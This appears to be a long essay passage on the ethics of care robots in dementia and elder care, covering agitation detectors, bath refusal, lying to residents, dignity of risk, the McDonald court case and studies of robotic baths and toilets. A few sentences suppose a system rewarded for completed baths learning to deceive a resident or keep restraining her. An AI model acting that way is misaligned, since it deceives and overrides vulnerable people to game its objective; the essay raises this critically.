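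*Multimodal Detection of Agitation in People With Dementia in Clinical Settings* (Badawi, Elmoghazy et al., 2025) reports a study in which ten hospital patients with severe dementia wore wristbands that measured pulse, skin temperature, sweating and movement. Software tailored to each patient identified agitation with up to 99% accuracy and gave at least six minutes' warning, which could be enough time for a carer in a bathroom to hold off undressing someone. A second system, which used video, reached 95% accuracy. But the cameras were only in common areas and recorded no sound, so the video data included no bathing and no spoken refusals. Warm water would presumably also affect the wristband readings by changing a person's skin temperature and pulse, whether or not she was upset.

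A model that predicts a rare event can be highly accurate but of little use. *Benchmarking Early Agitation Prediction in Community-Dwelling People with Dementia Using Multimodal Sensors* (Abedi, Chu and Khan, 2025) used motion detectors and health readings from the homes of 56 people to predict agitation in six-hour periods. Agitation occurred in only about 1 in 80 periods, so a model that never raised an alarm would be right 98.75% of the time. A more useful model caught 84% of the agitated periods in people whose data had not been used to train it. It also raised false alarms in 12% of the calm periods, which were so common that only about 8% of its alarms were correct.

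The people who label the training data also disagree. When Gozalo and colleagues trained observers to code the same bath, agreement between two observers on whether the resident had grabbed the care worker was 0.85, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on whether the resident had called for help or protested was 0.27. The observers disagreed partly over when a loud protest counted as a yell, but a detector that learns from such labels will still be least reliable on spoken protests, which are the most common kind of refusal and often the first.

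Robots cannot rely on speech recognition to detect refusal. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, a widely used system got about 21% of words wrong when people with dementia gave voice commands, compared with 8% for older people without cognitive impairment. Bono, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Multimodal sensing and machine learning for continuous monitoring of agitation in dementia* that there was still no robust way to detect agitation. For now, a robot has to decide how to act using a detector that is often wrong.

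### When a flag should stop the bath

Suppose a robot gives 100 baths, and the person refuses in 10 of them. Its detector catches 90% of the refusals and wrongly flags 15% of the other baths. These numbers are illustrative.

| | She refuses | She does not refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector flags a refusal | 9 | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| The detector flags nothing | 1 | 76.5 | 77.5 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

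Only 9 of the 22.5 flags (40%) are right. Staff would soon notice that the robot usually stops when no one has refused, and might ask the manufacturer to make it less sensitive. *An interpretable machine learning tool for in-home monitoring of agitation episodes* describes a similar approach in a home monitor, whose traffic-light display cuts false alerts by concentrating on the cases where the software is most confident. This makes sense for a monitor, since busy clinicians will ignore one that keeps giving false alerts, but in a bath, a missed refusal means that a machine washes someone against her will.

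Suppose that forcing a bath on someone is nine times as bad as stopping needlessly, and let *p* be the chance that she is refusing. The expected harm is then 9*p* from carrying on and 1 − *p* from stopping, so stopping is better whenever *p* is above 10%. After a flag, *p* is 40%, so the robot should stop the bath at every flag, even though most flags are wrong. Without a flag, *p* is about 1.3%, and the robot can continue.

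Over the 100 baths, obeying the flags causes 22.5 units of harm, from 13.5 needless stops and one forced bath, while ignoring them causes 90 units. Accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a detector, because this one is correct for 85.5 of the 100 baths, while one that never flagged anything would be correct for 90.

The rule has an awkward consequence for people who rarely refuse. If a person really refused only 1 bath in 100, fewer than 6% of the flags would be right, and the robot should apparently ignore them. So if a woman accepted a hundred baths and then objected to one, the robot would ignore her.

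The robot can pause instead of ending the bath. It can lift the sponge away, keep the woman warm under a towel and ask whether she wants to go on, which takes perhaps 20 seconds. If such a pause is only a fifth as bad as a needless stop, it is worth making whenever the chance of refusal is above about 2%. Her answer, or a care worker's look at her face, then decides whether the bath continues. If she has plainly said "stop", the robot should stop without weighing these odds.

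The figure of nine is a value judgement, so nobody can measure it. It would be lower if stopping left faeces on broken skin. The 90% is an average, and a detector that catches nearly everyone who shouts may miss most of the people who freeze.

### After the stop

In *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals*, Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues (2022) asked 12 care assistants and 20 family carers in England what they do when someone refuses care.

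When a person with dementia refuses care, staff often wait. One assistant described a man who was sitting in a wet chair and would have fought anyone who tried to change him. The staff reluctantly left him there, and he accepted help later. Waiting can turn into neglect if nobody is responsible for going back, so someone should set a time to return. The time of day may also matter. In Abedi and colleagues' data, 92% of agitated periods came after noon, which suggests trying a morning wash with people who refuse in the evening.

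If changing the time of day doesn't help, a different way of washing may. Another assistant stopped showering a woman who hated it and instead washed her one part at a time, which the assistant thought also let her check the woman's skin better. A guide from the University of Iowa (2023) tells staff to ask what the bath is for, what form would suit the person and how often the person needs it. If the purpose is to clean urine off the skin, for example, staff don't need to wash the person's hair. Staff should also check for pain before any second attempt, and Backhouse and colleagues' 2025 review recommends treating it before care begins.

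A person who refuses care from one worker sometimes accepts it from another. In the English study, care home staff would fetch a colleague the resident liked, or send two workers and have only one of them talk, so as not to overwhelm him. A robot could also call for help, and it should request the helper the person prefers rather than whoever is nearest. A new person's arrival can also quiet someone without reassuring him. One wife said her husband stopped yelling as soon as a neighbour came in, but he may have stopped only out of politeness.

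Staff and families also leave some care undone. One family told a care home to let their relative grow a beard rather than upset him by shaving him, and a wife let her husband keep his pyjamas on. Skipping a bath may do less harm than people assume. *Not as simple as it seems* reports observations of 50 bed baths and 50 showers in eight nursing homes. Staff failed to clean each part of the body properly at least 88% of the time, often because they skipped it or only sprayed it with water. A bath like that distresses a resident who resists it and does little to clean her. Washing her groin well, with her agreement, would probably do more for her health.

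### Repeated asking and restraint

Leaving and asking again later is good practice, but it can also wear someone down. If a woman doesn't want a bath but has a 20% chance of giving in each time she is asked, the chance that she has agreed at least once after five requests is 67%. A care worker may run out of time or patience after five refusals, but a robot can keep asking all day, and its log will include her agreement without the earlier refusals.

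The number of requests therefore needs a limit. For example, after two refusals the robot could hand the decision to a care worker and not mention the bath again that day. Staff can ask how many refusals would prevent the bath, because if no number would, the person can only delay saying yes.

Some family carers in the English study carried on when the person refused. One daughter kept cutting her mother's nails while her mother said that it hurt. Backhouse and colleagues note that where carers went ahead, the person refusing was a woman. The wet man got his way because the staff expected violence. These few cases suggest that a refusal may count for more when the person is strong enough to enforce it. The threat of a punch would not stop a robot. This could make it fairer, if it stopped as readily for a weak push as for a strong one, but it also removes one reason carers now stop.

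Restraint means restricting someone's movement or behaviour, for example by holding their wrists, strapping them in or sedating them. Morris and colleagues describe rules in several countries that allow restrictive measures only as a last resort, in the mildest form and for the shortest time. They also quote the Canadian Nurses Association's definition of least restrictive measures, which requires nurses to limit interference with people's rights "while still achieving the desired health outcomes". If the desired outcome is a finished bath, respecting a person's refusal can never count as the least restrictive option, because it doesn't achieve that outcome.

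Machines can restrain people without anyone deciding that they should. A belt on a bath lift protects a woman from falling, but it becomes a restraint if staff keep it fastened to stop her from leaving instead of lowering the seat and undoing it when she asks. A robot can also restrain people if it learns in training to keep its grip when someone pushes against it. Even a target of fewer refusals is risky, because a care home could meet it by sedating people.

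### Lying to get someone washed

Coaxing ranges from harmless to dishonest. I Advance Senior Care's *Better Bathing for Residents With Alzheimer's* describes nursing assistants who won residents over by promising a milkshake afterwards or reminding them that their family would visit that day. Neither approach is deceptive if the milkshake arrives and the family is coming. The "wash up" in the training video is harder to judge. The aide tricked the resident if she gave her the same bath under another name, but not if she brought a basin and a cloth instead, because the resident then accepted a different kind of wash.

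Suppose a woman has soiled herself, her skin is sore, and she won't let anyone wash her. She keeps asking for her daughter, who lives abroad and is not coming. A care worker tells her that her daughter is coming at eleven and will want to see her looking nice, and the woman then lets the worker wash her.

There is a serious case for the lie. Her skin needed attention soon, and explaining this had not worked because she could not remember the explanation. If the realistic alternative was for two people to hold her down, the lie spared her pain and terror. Telling the truth can also be cruel to people with dementia. A woman who asks for her dead husband may grieve afresh each time someone tells her he is dead. She might also have approved of the lie, since many people, when asked while well, say they would prefer a kind lie to a struggle.

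However, she agreed only to see her daughter, not to be washed, so the lie overrode her refusal as force would have, though more gently. She may then spend the morning watching the door for her daughter. Even if she forgets the promise, she may still feel let down. In Backhouse and colleagues' 2025 review, trust in the caregiver was the main thing that made people accept care. A home-care worker told them that arriving late for a promised visit had unsettled one man and broken "a little bit of the trust". Promising a visit from a daughter who never arrives could damage trust more.

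Lying to a person with dementia to get her to accept care also removes the reason to find out why she refused. If the lie works, nobody learns that the water was too cold or that lifting her arm hurts, and the staff will need another lie next time. Lying becomes routine much more easily than force does, because it is quiet and leaves no bruises.

The case for lying is strongest when the wash cannot wait and the only alternative left is force. It is weak for an ordinary shower, because staff can leave the woman alone. In either case, a care worker can often respond to the feeling instead, without inventing anything. For example, the worker could say, "You're missing her. What's she like?" This may calm the woman enough to accept a warm cloth.

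A robot should never get a resident to bathe by falsely telling her that her daughter is coming. A system rewarded for completed baths could try different stories on each resident, find that this one works best on her, and repeat it every morning. A care worker who did that would at least have to face the resident when her daughter didn't arrive. A language model could also tell the lie without anyone intending it, because such models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, and "she'll be here soon" is a natural reply to someone asking for her daughter. Designers can reduce this risk by letting the robot mention only visits recorded in the home's diary.

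Human staff who lie to a resident to avoid using force should write down what they said, what they had tried first and why the wash could not wait. If the same lie appears in the notes every week, the home should change how it washes that resident.

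## Weighing safety against what the person wants

Care recipients also ask for things that could injure them. A woman who has fallen twice this winter may still want to walk to the toilet alone at three in the morning. Staff then have to decide how much of that risk she is entitled to take.

### Too little help and too much protection

If she gets too little help, the most obvious danger is a fall. A broken hip in old age usually means an operation and months of recovery, and many people never walk as well again. If she can't get up, she may lie on a cold floor for hours. If she stays in bed and nobody comes when she rings, she will eventually wet the sheets, and skin that stays damp with urine or faeces softens, breaks and can become infected. Some people drink less so that they won't need the toilet, which can leave them dehydrated.

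Too much protection causes harm more slowly. If a woman wears a pad every night and nobody takes her to the toilet, she gets out of the habit of holding on and may eventually lose the ability. She may also find it humiliating to wet herself on purpose when she could have used the toilet. If staff wheel her everywhere, her legs weaken and she becomes more likely to fall.

Care homes notice injuries from falls more readily than the harm done by too much protection. A fall leads to an incident report, a phone call to the family and perhaps a legal claim. Nobody files a report when a woman who could stand in March can no longer stand in September, and the staff will probably put it down to her age or her dementia. A home that judges itself by its incident reports will therefore tend to add protection, even when this means its residents lose the ability to walk sooner.

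### Dignity of risk

Dignity of risk is the idea that taking reasonable risks is part of adult life, so removing every risk from someone's life is an indignity. The American disability advocate Robert Perske popularised the phrase in the early 1970s, writing about people with intellectual disabilities whose carers kept them from ordinary activities to protect them. People who work in aged care now use it too.

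In *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, Sorell and Draper (2014) describe an older person who would rather be bruised for a week than stay in a chair or use a walker. People normally let a 45-year-old make that choice, and Sorell and Draper see no reason to treat an older person differently if her mind is sound. They accept that a fall that is minor at 45 may be serious at 90. But they want the bar for overruling someone to stay high, because a cautious enough safety rule would leave an old person with hardly any choices.

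Dignity of risk applies only to risks that a person has chosen. A woman who walks to the toilet alone because nobody answers her bell has not chosen that risk, though staff at a short-staffed home may be tempted to call leaving her to walk alone respect for her independence. One way to tell whether a person chose the risk is to ask whether someone would have come if they had rung.

She also needs the capacity to make this decision. If dementia stops her from remembering that she falls, a surrogate might still accept some danger on her behalf, for example because she is calmer on days when she has walked. The surrogate should be willing to say how bad an injury he is prepared to risk.

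Respecting someone's choices could make her safer. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences* found that residents who experienced more autonomy had better wellbeing, whatever their age or country. They were also more willing to rely on staff. If autonomy causes this willingness, a woman who trusts the staff not to take over may be more likely to ring for help before she gets up.

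### How help creates dependence

*Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care* (Barton, Baltes and Orzech, 1980) examined how staff behaviour contributes to dependence. The researchers observed 17 staff and 36 residents and recorded the sequence in which they responded to each other. When residents behaved dependently, for example by waiting for someone to wash or dress them, staff tended to reward them with help and attention. Staff encouraged residents much less for doing things themselves.

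Baltes and Hans-Werner Wahl later called this the "dependency-support script". *The distinctiveness of human aging II* explains that staff often treat older people as needing help whether or not they do, and that this treatment can create the need.

Suppose a woman takes four minutes to put on her cardigan. If she does it herself, the care worker makes the bed in silence. If she holds out her arms and waits, the worker dresses her in one minute and chats while doing so. Over the weeks the woman tries less, because she gets company only when she waits. The worker is also rewarded for taking over, since it saves three minutes each morning. After several months without practice, the woman's shoulder has stiffened and she can no longer reach the sleeve. Her care plan now correctly records that she needs help with dressing.

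For the Dutch study *The Support of Autonomy for Nursing Home Residents with Dementia*, Hoek, Verbeek and colleagues (2019) made 1,815 structured observations of morning care involving 55 residents on eight wards. Staff gave only limited support to residents' autonomy and took over tasks regardless of what each person could manage.

Excess disability is disability beyond what an illness itself causes. To reduce it, Hanniffy and Kelly (2025) trained three staff members to divide daily tasks into steps and to begin with the smallest prompt that might work (*Using Behavioural Skills Training with Healthcare Staff to Promote Greater Independence*). A worker helping a woman wash her face could first put the cloth where she can see it, then suggest that she use it, then guide her hand. The worker would wash her only if all of this failed.

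A robot could be good at letting someone dress herself, because it doesn't get bored while she spends four minutes on a cardigan. But if one robot has to get twenty people up before breakfast, or if its score depends on speed, it has the same reason to take over as a hurried care worker. To avoid this, its designers would have to count what the person does for herself as a success.

### The McDonald case

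Elaine McDonald, a former prima ballerina of the Scottish Ballet, fought a London council over such a choice for more than five years. The European Court of Human Rights' *CASE OF McDONALD v. THE UNITED KINGDOM* (2014) sets out the facts. A stroke in 1999, when she was 56, severely limited her mobility. In 2006 she fell and broke her hip in several places, and two more falls put her back in hospital. A bladder condition made her urinate two or three times a night. She was not incontinent, but she could not safely reach a toilet or commode by herself.

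Kensington and Chelsea council at first paid for a carer to help Ms McDonald at night. In November 2008 it told her it would cut her weekly funding from £703 to £450, assuming she would use incontinence pads instead. It put the cost of a night-time carer at £22,270 a year, or roughly £20 to £30 per trip to the commode. The council also argued that pads would protect her from falls and give her more privacy and independence. She replied that being treated as incontinent would take away all sense of dignity.

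The case depended largely on how the council described her needs. In 2008 it assessed her as needing "assistance to use the commode at night". It referred to her "night-time toileting needs" in a review in November 2009, and to her "need to be kept safe from falling and injuring herself" in another in April 2010. Pads meet the last of these needs very well but do nothing to meet the first. By choosing which need to aim for, the council had settled the matter before anyone compared the options. The designer of a care robot could do the same with one line of the robot's objective.

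In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of McDonald) v Royal Borough of Kensington* (2011), four of the five judges ruled that the council was entitled to reassess McDonald's needs and that its later proposal met them. They also found no interference with her right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, since the council had consulted her at length and let her choose other details of her care. Even if there had been an interference, they thought it would have been justified because incontinence pads protected her from injury and gave her more privacy, and because of the interests of the council's other clients.

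Lady Hale dissented. She argued that needing help to reach a toilet is so different from being unable to control one's bladder that it was irrational to meet that need with incontinence pads. According to Harris's *Case Summary and Comment* (2011), the majority relied on unchallenged evidence that giving pads to people who were not incontinent was widespread and accepted practice. Lady Hale answered that forcing pads on someone was not accepted practice.

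She also thought the majority's reasoning would let a council leave a person lying in her faeces until morning, or withdraw help during the day. According to UKSC Blog, she believed the only limit would then be how rarely carers could change the pads without causing infection or nappy rash. Lord Walker said he deplored this suggestion. Lord Brown replied that the decision depended on the facts of the case, and that Ms McDonald had turned down sheltered housing with staff available at night.

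The best argument for the majority is that when judges order expensive care for one person, the council has to decide whom to refuse instead, as the law blog Head of Legal points out. A reader of the blog replied that this argument works only if money is the reason for refusing care. In a hospital or care home, where staff are already on duty at night, a trip to the toilet costs little extra. If leaving someone in a pad does not even interfere with her private life, the staff can do it without having to cite a lack of money.

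The European court partly corrected this in 2014. It accepted that the cut could affect Ms McDonald's private life, because it might make her live in a way that conflicted with her strongly held idea of who she was, and treated it as an interference. The interference was unlawful between 21 November 2008 and 4 November 2009, because the council had failed to provide the help it had assessed her as needing. The court therefore found a violation and awarded her €1,000. The sum was small partly because she had still had a carer at least four nights a week, and her partner had helped on the other nights.

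She lost on everything after that date. The court said that governments have wide discretion over how to share out scarce money, and that the British courts had weighed her interests properly. According to the Disability Law Service, which represented her, hers was the first case about services for a disabled person in which the court found a breach of Article 8. But it found the breach because the council had not followed its own paperwork. Both courts decided only that the council was allowed to choose pads, not that pads were the best choice for her.

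The case is also a reason not to assume that people would rather have nobody with them in the bathroom. The council offered Ms McDonald nights without a carer, but she wanted one. Its 2010 review noted that other clients had disliked the idea of pads but came to appreciate them once they had tried them. Some of these clients may really have changed their minds, while others may have got used to the only option they were offered.

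### Which value should come first

Several researchers have tried to settle such conflicts in advance by ranking values. Sorell and Draper developed a ranking for ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted the Care-O-bot robot to help older people at home. They list six values. Autonomy means setting one's own goals and choosing how to pursue them, while independence means achieving those goals without anyone's help or permission. The others are enablement (having the means to act), safety, privacy and social connectedness.

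Sorell and Draper put autonomy first. They argued that a robot may refuse to throw its owner off a balcony, but should normally let her risk harm that is minor, or more serious but still tolerable. They considered whether her choices should count for less as she becomes more dependent on carers, whose own lives her decisions restrict. They were not persuaded, and placed the burden of proof on the carers.

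However, their robot was meant for people with moderate physical disability and almost no cognitive impairment. They say this group does not face the question of trading autonomy against high dependence, but it comes up every day in intimate care. Ms McDonald had plenty of autonomy and almost no independence in the bathroom. Because another fall could have been very serious, she might not have got the commode even under a rule that puts autonomy first.

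*Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) then tested the ranking on 123 people in 21 focus groups in Britain, France and the Netherlands. Each group consisted of older people, family and other unpaid carers, or professional carers. One of the four stories they discussed was about Louis, a 75-year-old who falls about once a week and usually gets up with his robot's help. After one fall he lay on the floor for hours and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law, who had to look after him, want the robot to alert them whenever he falls, but he refuses.

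Participants generally put autonomy above the other values, but not when serious harm was likely. Every group mostly felt that the robot should call for help if Louis stayed down, whatever he said. Most participants supported a compromise that let him choose who received the alert and, within limits, how long the robot waited before sending it, but did not let him switch the alert off. One professional carer would have told him that without alerts, "we can't support you staying at home any more".

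This moderately supports the ranking. The stories were written to bring out conflicts between the six values, and Draper and Sorell looked for those same values in the transcripts, so the discussions were not a strong test of whether the list was complete. The participants were also discussing an imaginary man, and people may be less willing to give up the off switch when they are the ones who fall.

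In *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, Jenkins and Draper (2015) drew on the same focus groups and concluded that carers may limit someone's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. They also argued that carers' interests can sometimes outweigh an older person's. For example, a man's interest in gambling online for fun may matter less than his family's interest in not having to deal with his debts.

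Restricting someone now to protect her autonomy later is reasonable after an operation. If a woman accepts an escort to the toilet for six weeks while her hip heals, she may be able to walk alone for years. But the same argument can justify almost any restriction, so it helps to estimate what she would gain. Say that the six weeks would cut her risk of a second fracture from 20% to 10%, and that a fracture would stop her walking for a year. The escort then prevents an average of 5.2 weeks of being unable to walk. If she hates being escorted as much as she would hate being unable to walk, six weeks of it is worse for her than the 5.2 weeks it prevents, but if she minds it half as much, it is worth having. Only she can say how much she minds, and the estimate assumes that the escort will stop after six weeks.

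Nightly pads do badly by this standard. They have no end date, and they could well reduce her control later on.

In a more recent nursing home study, *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) consulted 23 residents, care workers, therapists, relatives and bystanders about a robot that would fetch residents and walk with them to therapy. Everyone except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate a resident who refused to go. But all the groups agreed that if she still refused, her autonomy should come before the care others thought she needed.

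They agreed less when residents wanted to walk back to their rooms alone. Care workers worried about accidents, and one said that in this case "safety comes first". Zhong and Schmiedel rank neither safety nor the residents' wishes higher here, and encourage designers to look for ways to protect both. One resident wanted to walk alone to avoid having to tell the robot where to go, and another didn't want to burden it. The second resident might happily have accepted company if someone had explained that this wouldn't burden the robot.

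Different professions may also rank the same values differently. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which an older person asked a robot to stop filming in the bathroom, where it was monitoring for falls. Medical staff were concerned about the person's dignity and wanted to respect the request. Caregivers thought monitoring was part of their duty, even if it infringed on dignity and autonomy.

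### Three ways to choose for one night

An AI system that helps a care home plan night-time care needs a more exact rule than "autonomy normally comes first". The table scores three ways to help a woman who needs the toilet at night. The scores are illustrative, and 1 is best. A high score for staff time means the option uses little of it.

| Option | Safety | Her preference | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
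| She wears a pad | 0.98 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A care worker escorts her to a commode | 0.93 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| She walks alone, and a sensor alerts staff if she falls | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

One method is to multiply each score by a weight that reflects its importance and add the results. With weights of 0.7 for safety, 0.1 for preference and 0.2 for staff time, the pad's total is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.876. The next table gives the totals for this and two other sets of weights.

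| Weights (safety, preference, staff time) | Pad | Escorted commode | Walking alone | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.876 | 0.781 | 0.800 | Pad |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.788 | 0.778 | 0.800 | Walking alone |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.796 | 0.851 | 0.800 | Escorted commode |

All three sets of weights look sensible, but each leads to a different choice. Moving a tenth of the weight from safety to her preference changes the choice from the safest option to the most dangerous one. She most wants the commode, but it still loses too many points for staff time. It scores highest only if the extra weight for her preference comes from staff time instead.

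A manager who looked only at the result would not see that walking alone had scored highest because of a staff shortage. The system's report would sound like respect for the person's independence.

Another method, strict ranking, compares the options on the most important value first and uses the next value only to break ties. If safety comes first, the pad wins. It would still win if its safety score were only 0.931 against the commode's 0.93, however much she hated it. Exact ties are rare, so the lower-ranked values would almost never affect the choice.

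If the system puts her preference first, it chooses the commode. But if she liked walking alone even slightly more than being escorted, the system would have to let her walk alone, even though an escort would be safer and she would hardly have minded one. A strict ranking suits cases where the top item is a limit that the system can meet before considering other goals, such as a cap on how hard a robot may press.

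The third method, a **threshold**, removes every option below a minimum level of safety and then picks the one she likes best from the rest. A minimum of 0.90 rules out walking alone, so the method picks the commode, which she prefers to the pad. Any minimum from 0.90 to 0.93 gives the same answer, so nobody has to set it very precisely in her case. Above 0.93, only the pad remains.

The threshold matters more for someone whose first choice is to walk alone. A minimum of 0.90 overrules her, while one of 0.80 does not, and the scores are hardly accurate enough to treat 0.89 as forbidden and 0.91 as fine. An option near the line should therefore go to a person who can talk to her about it. For someone who understands the danger, dignity of risk is a reason to set the line fairly low. (Care regulations may limit how low a home can go.)

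Of the three rules, the threshold seems best for this choice. It is close to what most of the focus groups wanted for Louis, which was to let him make his own decisions above a minimum that he could not switch off. It also leaves staff time out of the comparison. If the home has nobody to take her to the commode, the system should record that the commode was unavailable, rather than that the pad was the best option for her, so that managers can count how often this happens.

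A safety score of 0.98 for the pad might be right if the only danger were a fall on the way to the toilet. It should be lower if a wet pad damages her skin, or if she loses control of her bladder over the following months, which a score for one night would not include. Lady Hale pointed to official guidance, which Harris summarises, that services should not offer pads too early because people may come to depend on them unnecessarily.

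The pad also protects her from falling only if she stays in bed. We can treat the safety scores as her chance of getting through a year without a serious injury. If she hates the pad and gets up by herself on some nights, she is only as safe on those nights as someone walking alone. At two nights a week, her overall score falls to about 0.98 − (2/7 × 0.18) = 0.93, and the pad is no safer than the escorted commode. Wet skin or lost strength would lower the score further.

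This correction affects the three methods differently. If the pad's true safety score is 0.92, a rule that puts safety first switches to the commode, which the threshold rule had already chosen. Under the first set of weights, the pad still ranks highest unless its safety score is below about 0.87, because it saves so much staff time. A home that uses such a system should therefore record sore skin, wet beds and nights when she gets up alone, as well as falls, and correct the scores as it learns more.

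## What happened when care homes used these devices

Researchers who studied robots in care homes mostly interviewed staff and watched them work. They rarely had records of sore skin, wet beds or refusals. In Japan, economists have also compared staffing and care quality across hundreds of homes. These studies explain fairly well why some devices went unused, but they contain much less about how residents felt when a device washed or lifted them.

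### A robot bathtub and three ideas of success

In 2011 a Danish care centre installed a "robot bathtub" that automated only the soaping and rinsing. The person lay on a wheeled couch, which staff pushed into a cylinder that enclosed her from neck to feet. The control panel was outside, where she could not reach it. One or two care workers still had to undress, position, dry and dress her.

Beedholm, Frederiksen and colleagues (2015), in *Attitudes to a robot bathtub in Danish elder care*, interviewed eight people between 6 and 17 months after the tub arrived: two managers, four nursing staff, and a woman and a man who had used it. The centre's manager helped choose the staff and the users.

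The regional manager who had bought the tub said that people loved it, but admitted that it did not work fully and had no economic potential. Both her examples of its success were about the staff, who had written to a local newspaper to defend the tub against a letter that called it degrading, and had asked for it back after another institution tried it. For her, the tub had succeeded because it changed how the staff thought about technology.

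The nursing staff did not think the bathing robot saved labour. It was too narrow for some of the people it was meant for, and others refused to use it. But the arguments about it had led the staff to think about what a good bath was. One nurse decided, after considering how the centre bathed people, that she would rather have the robot when she was old, which suggests worrying problems with the ordinary baths.

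The two users cared about getting clean and dry. The woman, one of the tub's most frequent users, called it lovely but disliked the smell of its soap and wanted to use her own. The man tried it twice and gave up. He said it only sprayed water and left him damp, and he preferred a shower, which took one helper instead of two.

The regional manager's enthusiasm would have been a poor guide for another home thinking of buying the tub. The interviews also provide little evidence of its effects on care, since they did not measure how long baths took, how clean people were or how often they refused to bathe. The same researchers had earlier filmed the tub in use and found that it changed assisted washing very little.

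In a second analysis, *What Was (Also) at Stake When a Robot Bathtub Was Implemented*, Beedholm, Frederiksen and Lomborg (2016) argued that the project helped construct the problem it was supposed to solve, by presenting ordinary bathing as offensive to older people and exhausting for staff. This may be true of the publicity around the tub. But the problem existed without a robot, since the Swedish resident who compared her weekly shower routine to the handling of cattle was not promoting one.

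### Toilets that wash and dry

Denmark made wash-and-dry toilets a national priority for 2014 to 2016, and its municipalities had about 4,600 in use by January 2016. *Transforming Bodywork in Eldercare with Wash-and-dry Toilets* (Hansen and Grosen, 2019) compares the official plans with what happened at two care centres and in one home-care district. Hansen and Grosen collected 118 policy documents, interviewed 35 employees and managers, and followed 17 employees through day, evening and night shifts.

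The policy documents treated cleaning someone after they use the toilet as a simple job that a machine could take over. The machine was supposed to save money, reduce physical strain and give people more dignity by sparing them the "help of human hands".

The toilets helped a few people considerably. Agnes, who lived at home, could use hers alone, which a care worker said gave her "an enormous freedom". She resented needing help and could be hostile to the people who gave it, so needing less of it also made their visits shorter and more pleasant. When her health got worse, she needed a special chair over the toilet, and the washing function did not work with it. She then needed three visits a day for help using the toilet, and she missed doing it by herself.

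Elsa, also at home, could move from her bed to a wheelchair by herself but still needed a care worker to help with her socks and slippers, push her to the bathroom and remove her pad. The worker could then leave the room while the toilet washed her, so she no longer needed help with one of the most intimate steps. Elsa asked for paper afterwards because it hurt to sit long enough for the dryer to finish. Without the toilet, she would probably have needed a wash in bed, which takes longer and is harder on the care worker's body.

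One care centre used the toilets to avoid conflicts with residents who had dementia and resisted being wiped. Some were startled by the water, and staff did not teach them to use the toilets. Teaching the others could take months, because a care worker had to stop other work whenever a resident seemed to need the toilet. When residents could not remember what to do, staff pressed the button for them. Hansen and Grosen point out that the time saved by avoiding a conflict is hard to account for. They did not count conflicts, so it is uncertain how many the toilets prevented.

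Another resident of the same centre, Maren, smiled broadly as the water came on and said, "This is fun!" Her visit took longer than it would have with an ordinary toilet, and she had started wiping herself with paper before the care worker persuaded her to let the machine wash her. Her enjoyment is a good reason to offer her the toilet, but it would be wrong to record the visit as a gain in independence.

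The other care centre had a wash-and-dry toilet in each of its 60 apartments but hardly used them. Over three shifts, the researcher saw the washing function used twice and heard of two residents who managed it alone. Some staff thought it cleaned badly. The municipality was also helping people stay in their own homes for longer, so many residents were too disabled to use the toilets by the time they moved in. Staff could work with different residents each day, so they often did not know who liked the washing function, and they had little time to teach anyone to use it.

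This is a particular problem when a municipality cuts its budget in advance. Suppose it expects each of 60 toilets to save ten minutes of work a day, so it cuts ten hours of staff time a day. If only six residents use the washing function, the toilets save one hour, and staff have to make up the other nine by hurrying, so residents who never use the machine would get worse care because of it.

Hansen and Grosen also object to the idea that human help with wiping is undignified. If officials repeat this idea often enough, people who still need that help may feel more ashamed, and those who give it may feel that their work is dirty. The social-dignity argument for robots carries the same risk. A home can offer the toilet as something a person might like without telling her that human help is degrading.

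The study describes some residents in detail, but its formal interviews were all with employees and managers. Hansen and Grosen report getting consent from management and from the employees they observed, but do not mention asking the residents whose bathrooms they stood outside.

### A shower that people travelled to use

The most favourable evidence from care recipients comes from an assisted living facility in Karlstad, Sweden, which installed a late prototype of a robotic shower called Poseidon. A chair with a hole in the seat, like a toilet seat, carries the person into a cabin with frosted sides, where several shower heads spray soap and water. Poseidon also has a hand shower and an emergency alarm.

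*Elderly and care personnel's user experiences of a robotic shower* (Bäccman, Bergkvist and Kristensson, 2020) draws on 11 interviews from before the shower arrived and 10 from four or five months later, split almost equally between older people and staff. The older participants were aged 58 to 82 and stayed at the facility for one or two weeks a month. The municipality selected people who needed help to shower, seemed likely to benefit and could take part in an interview.

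Before the robot arrived, staff thought the shower routine worked well and adapted to each person. The older people said they had little control over when or how long they showered, and that hurried staff took over tasks they could do themselves. They were also reluctant to complain about people they depended on.

After trying the robot, the older people said they felt more independent. One liked being able to shower when they wanted, "and not when someone comes and will shower me". The older people still needed help to undress, get into the chair and dry themselves. Staff liked the dry floor and the chance to stand back, but using the robot sometimes left their ward short-staffed. Some staff had valued the ordinary shower as a time to talk, though one found that working out how to use the new machine together was sociable too.

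The interviews are weak evidence on their own, since the older people had used the shower only one to four times and may have enjoyed the novelty. Bäccman and Bergkvist give more persuasive evidence from later use in *Digital assistive technology in health and elderly care*. They report that some people who live at home travel to the facility every week, by electric wheelchair or transport service, instead of having care workers shower them at home. Unlike survey participants rating an imaginary robot, these people have experienced both kinds of shower and make an effort to use the one they prefer. Bäccman and Bergkvist do not say how many people do this, or how many tried the shower and never came back.

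Bäccman and colleagues link these results to learned helplessness, a state in which someone stops trying because she has found that she cannot control a situation, even when trying would work. They cite research suggesting that it can spread between tasks, so a woman who has no say over her shower might also stop dressing herself. Giving her control of the shower might make her more active in other tasks. They also warn staff not to mistake learned helplessness for a lack of motivation.

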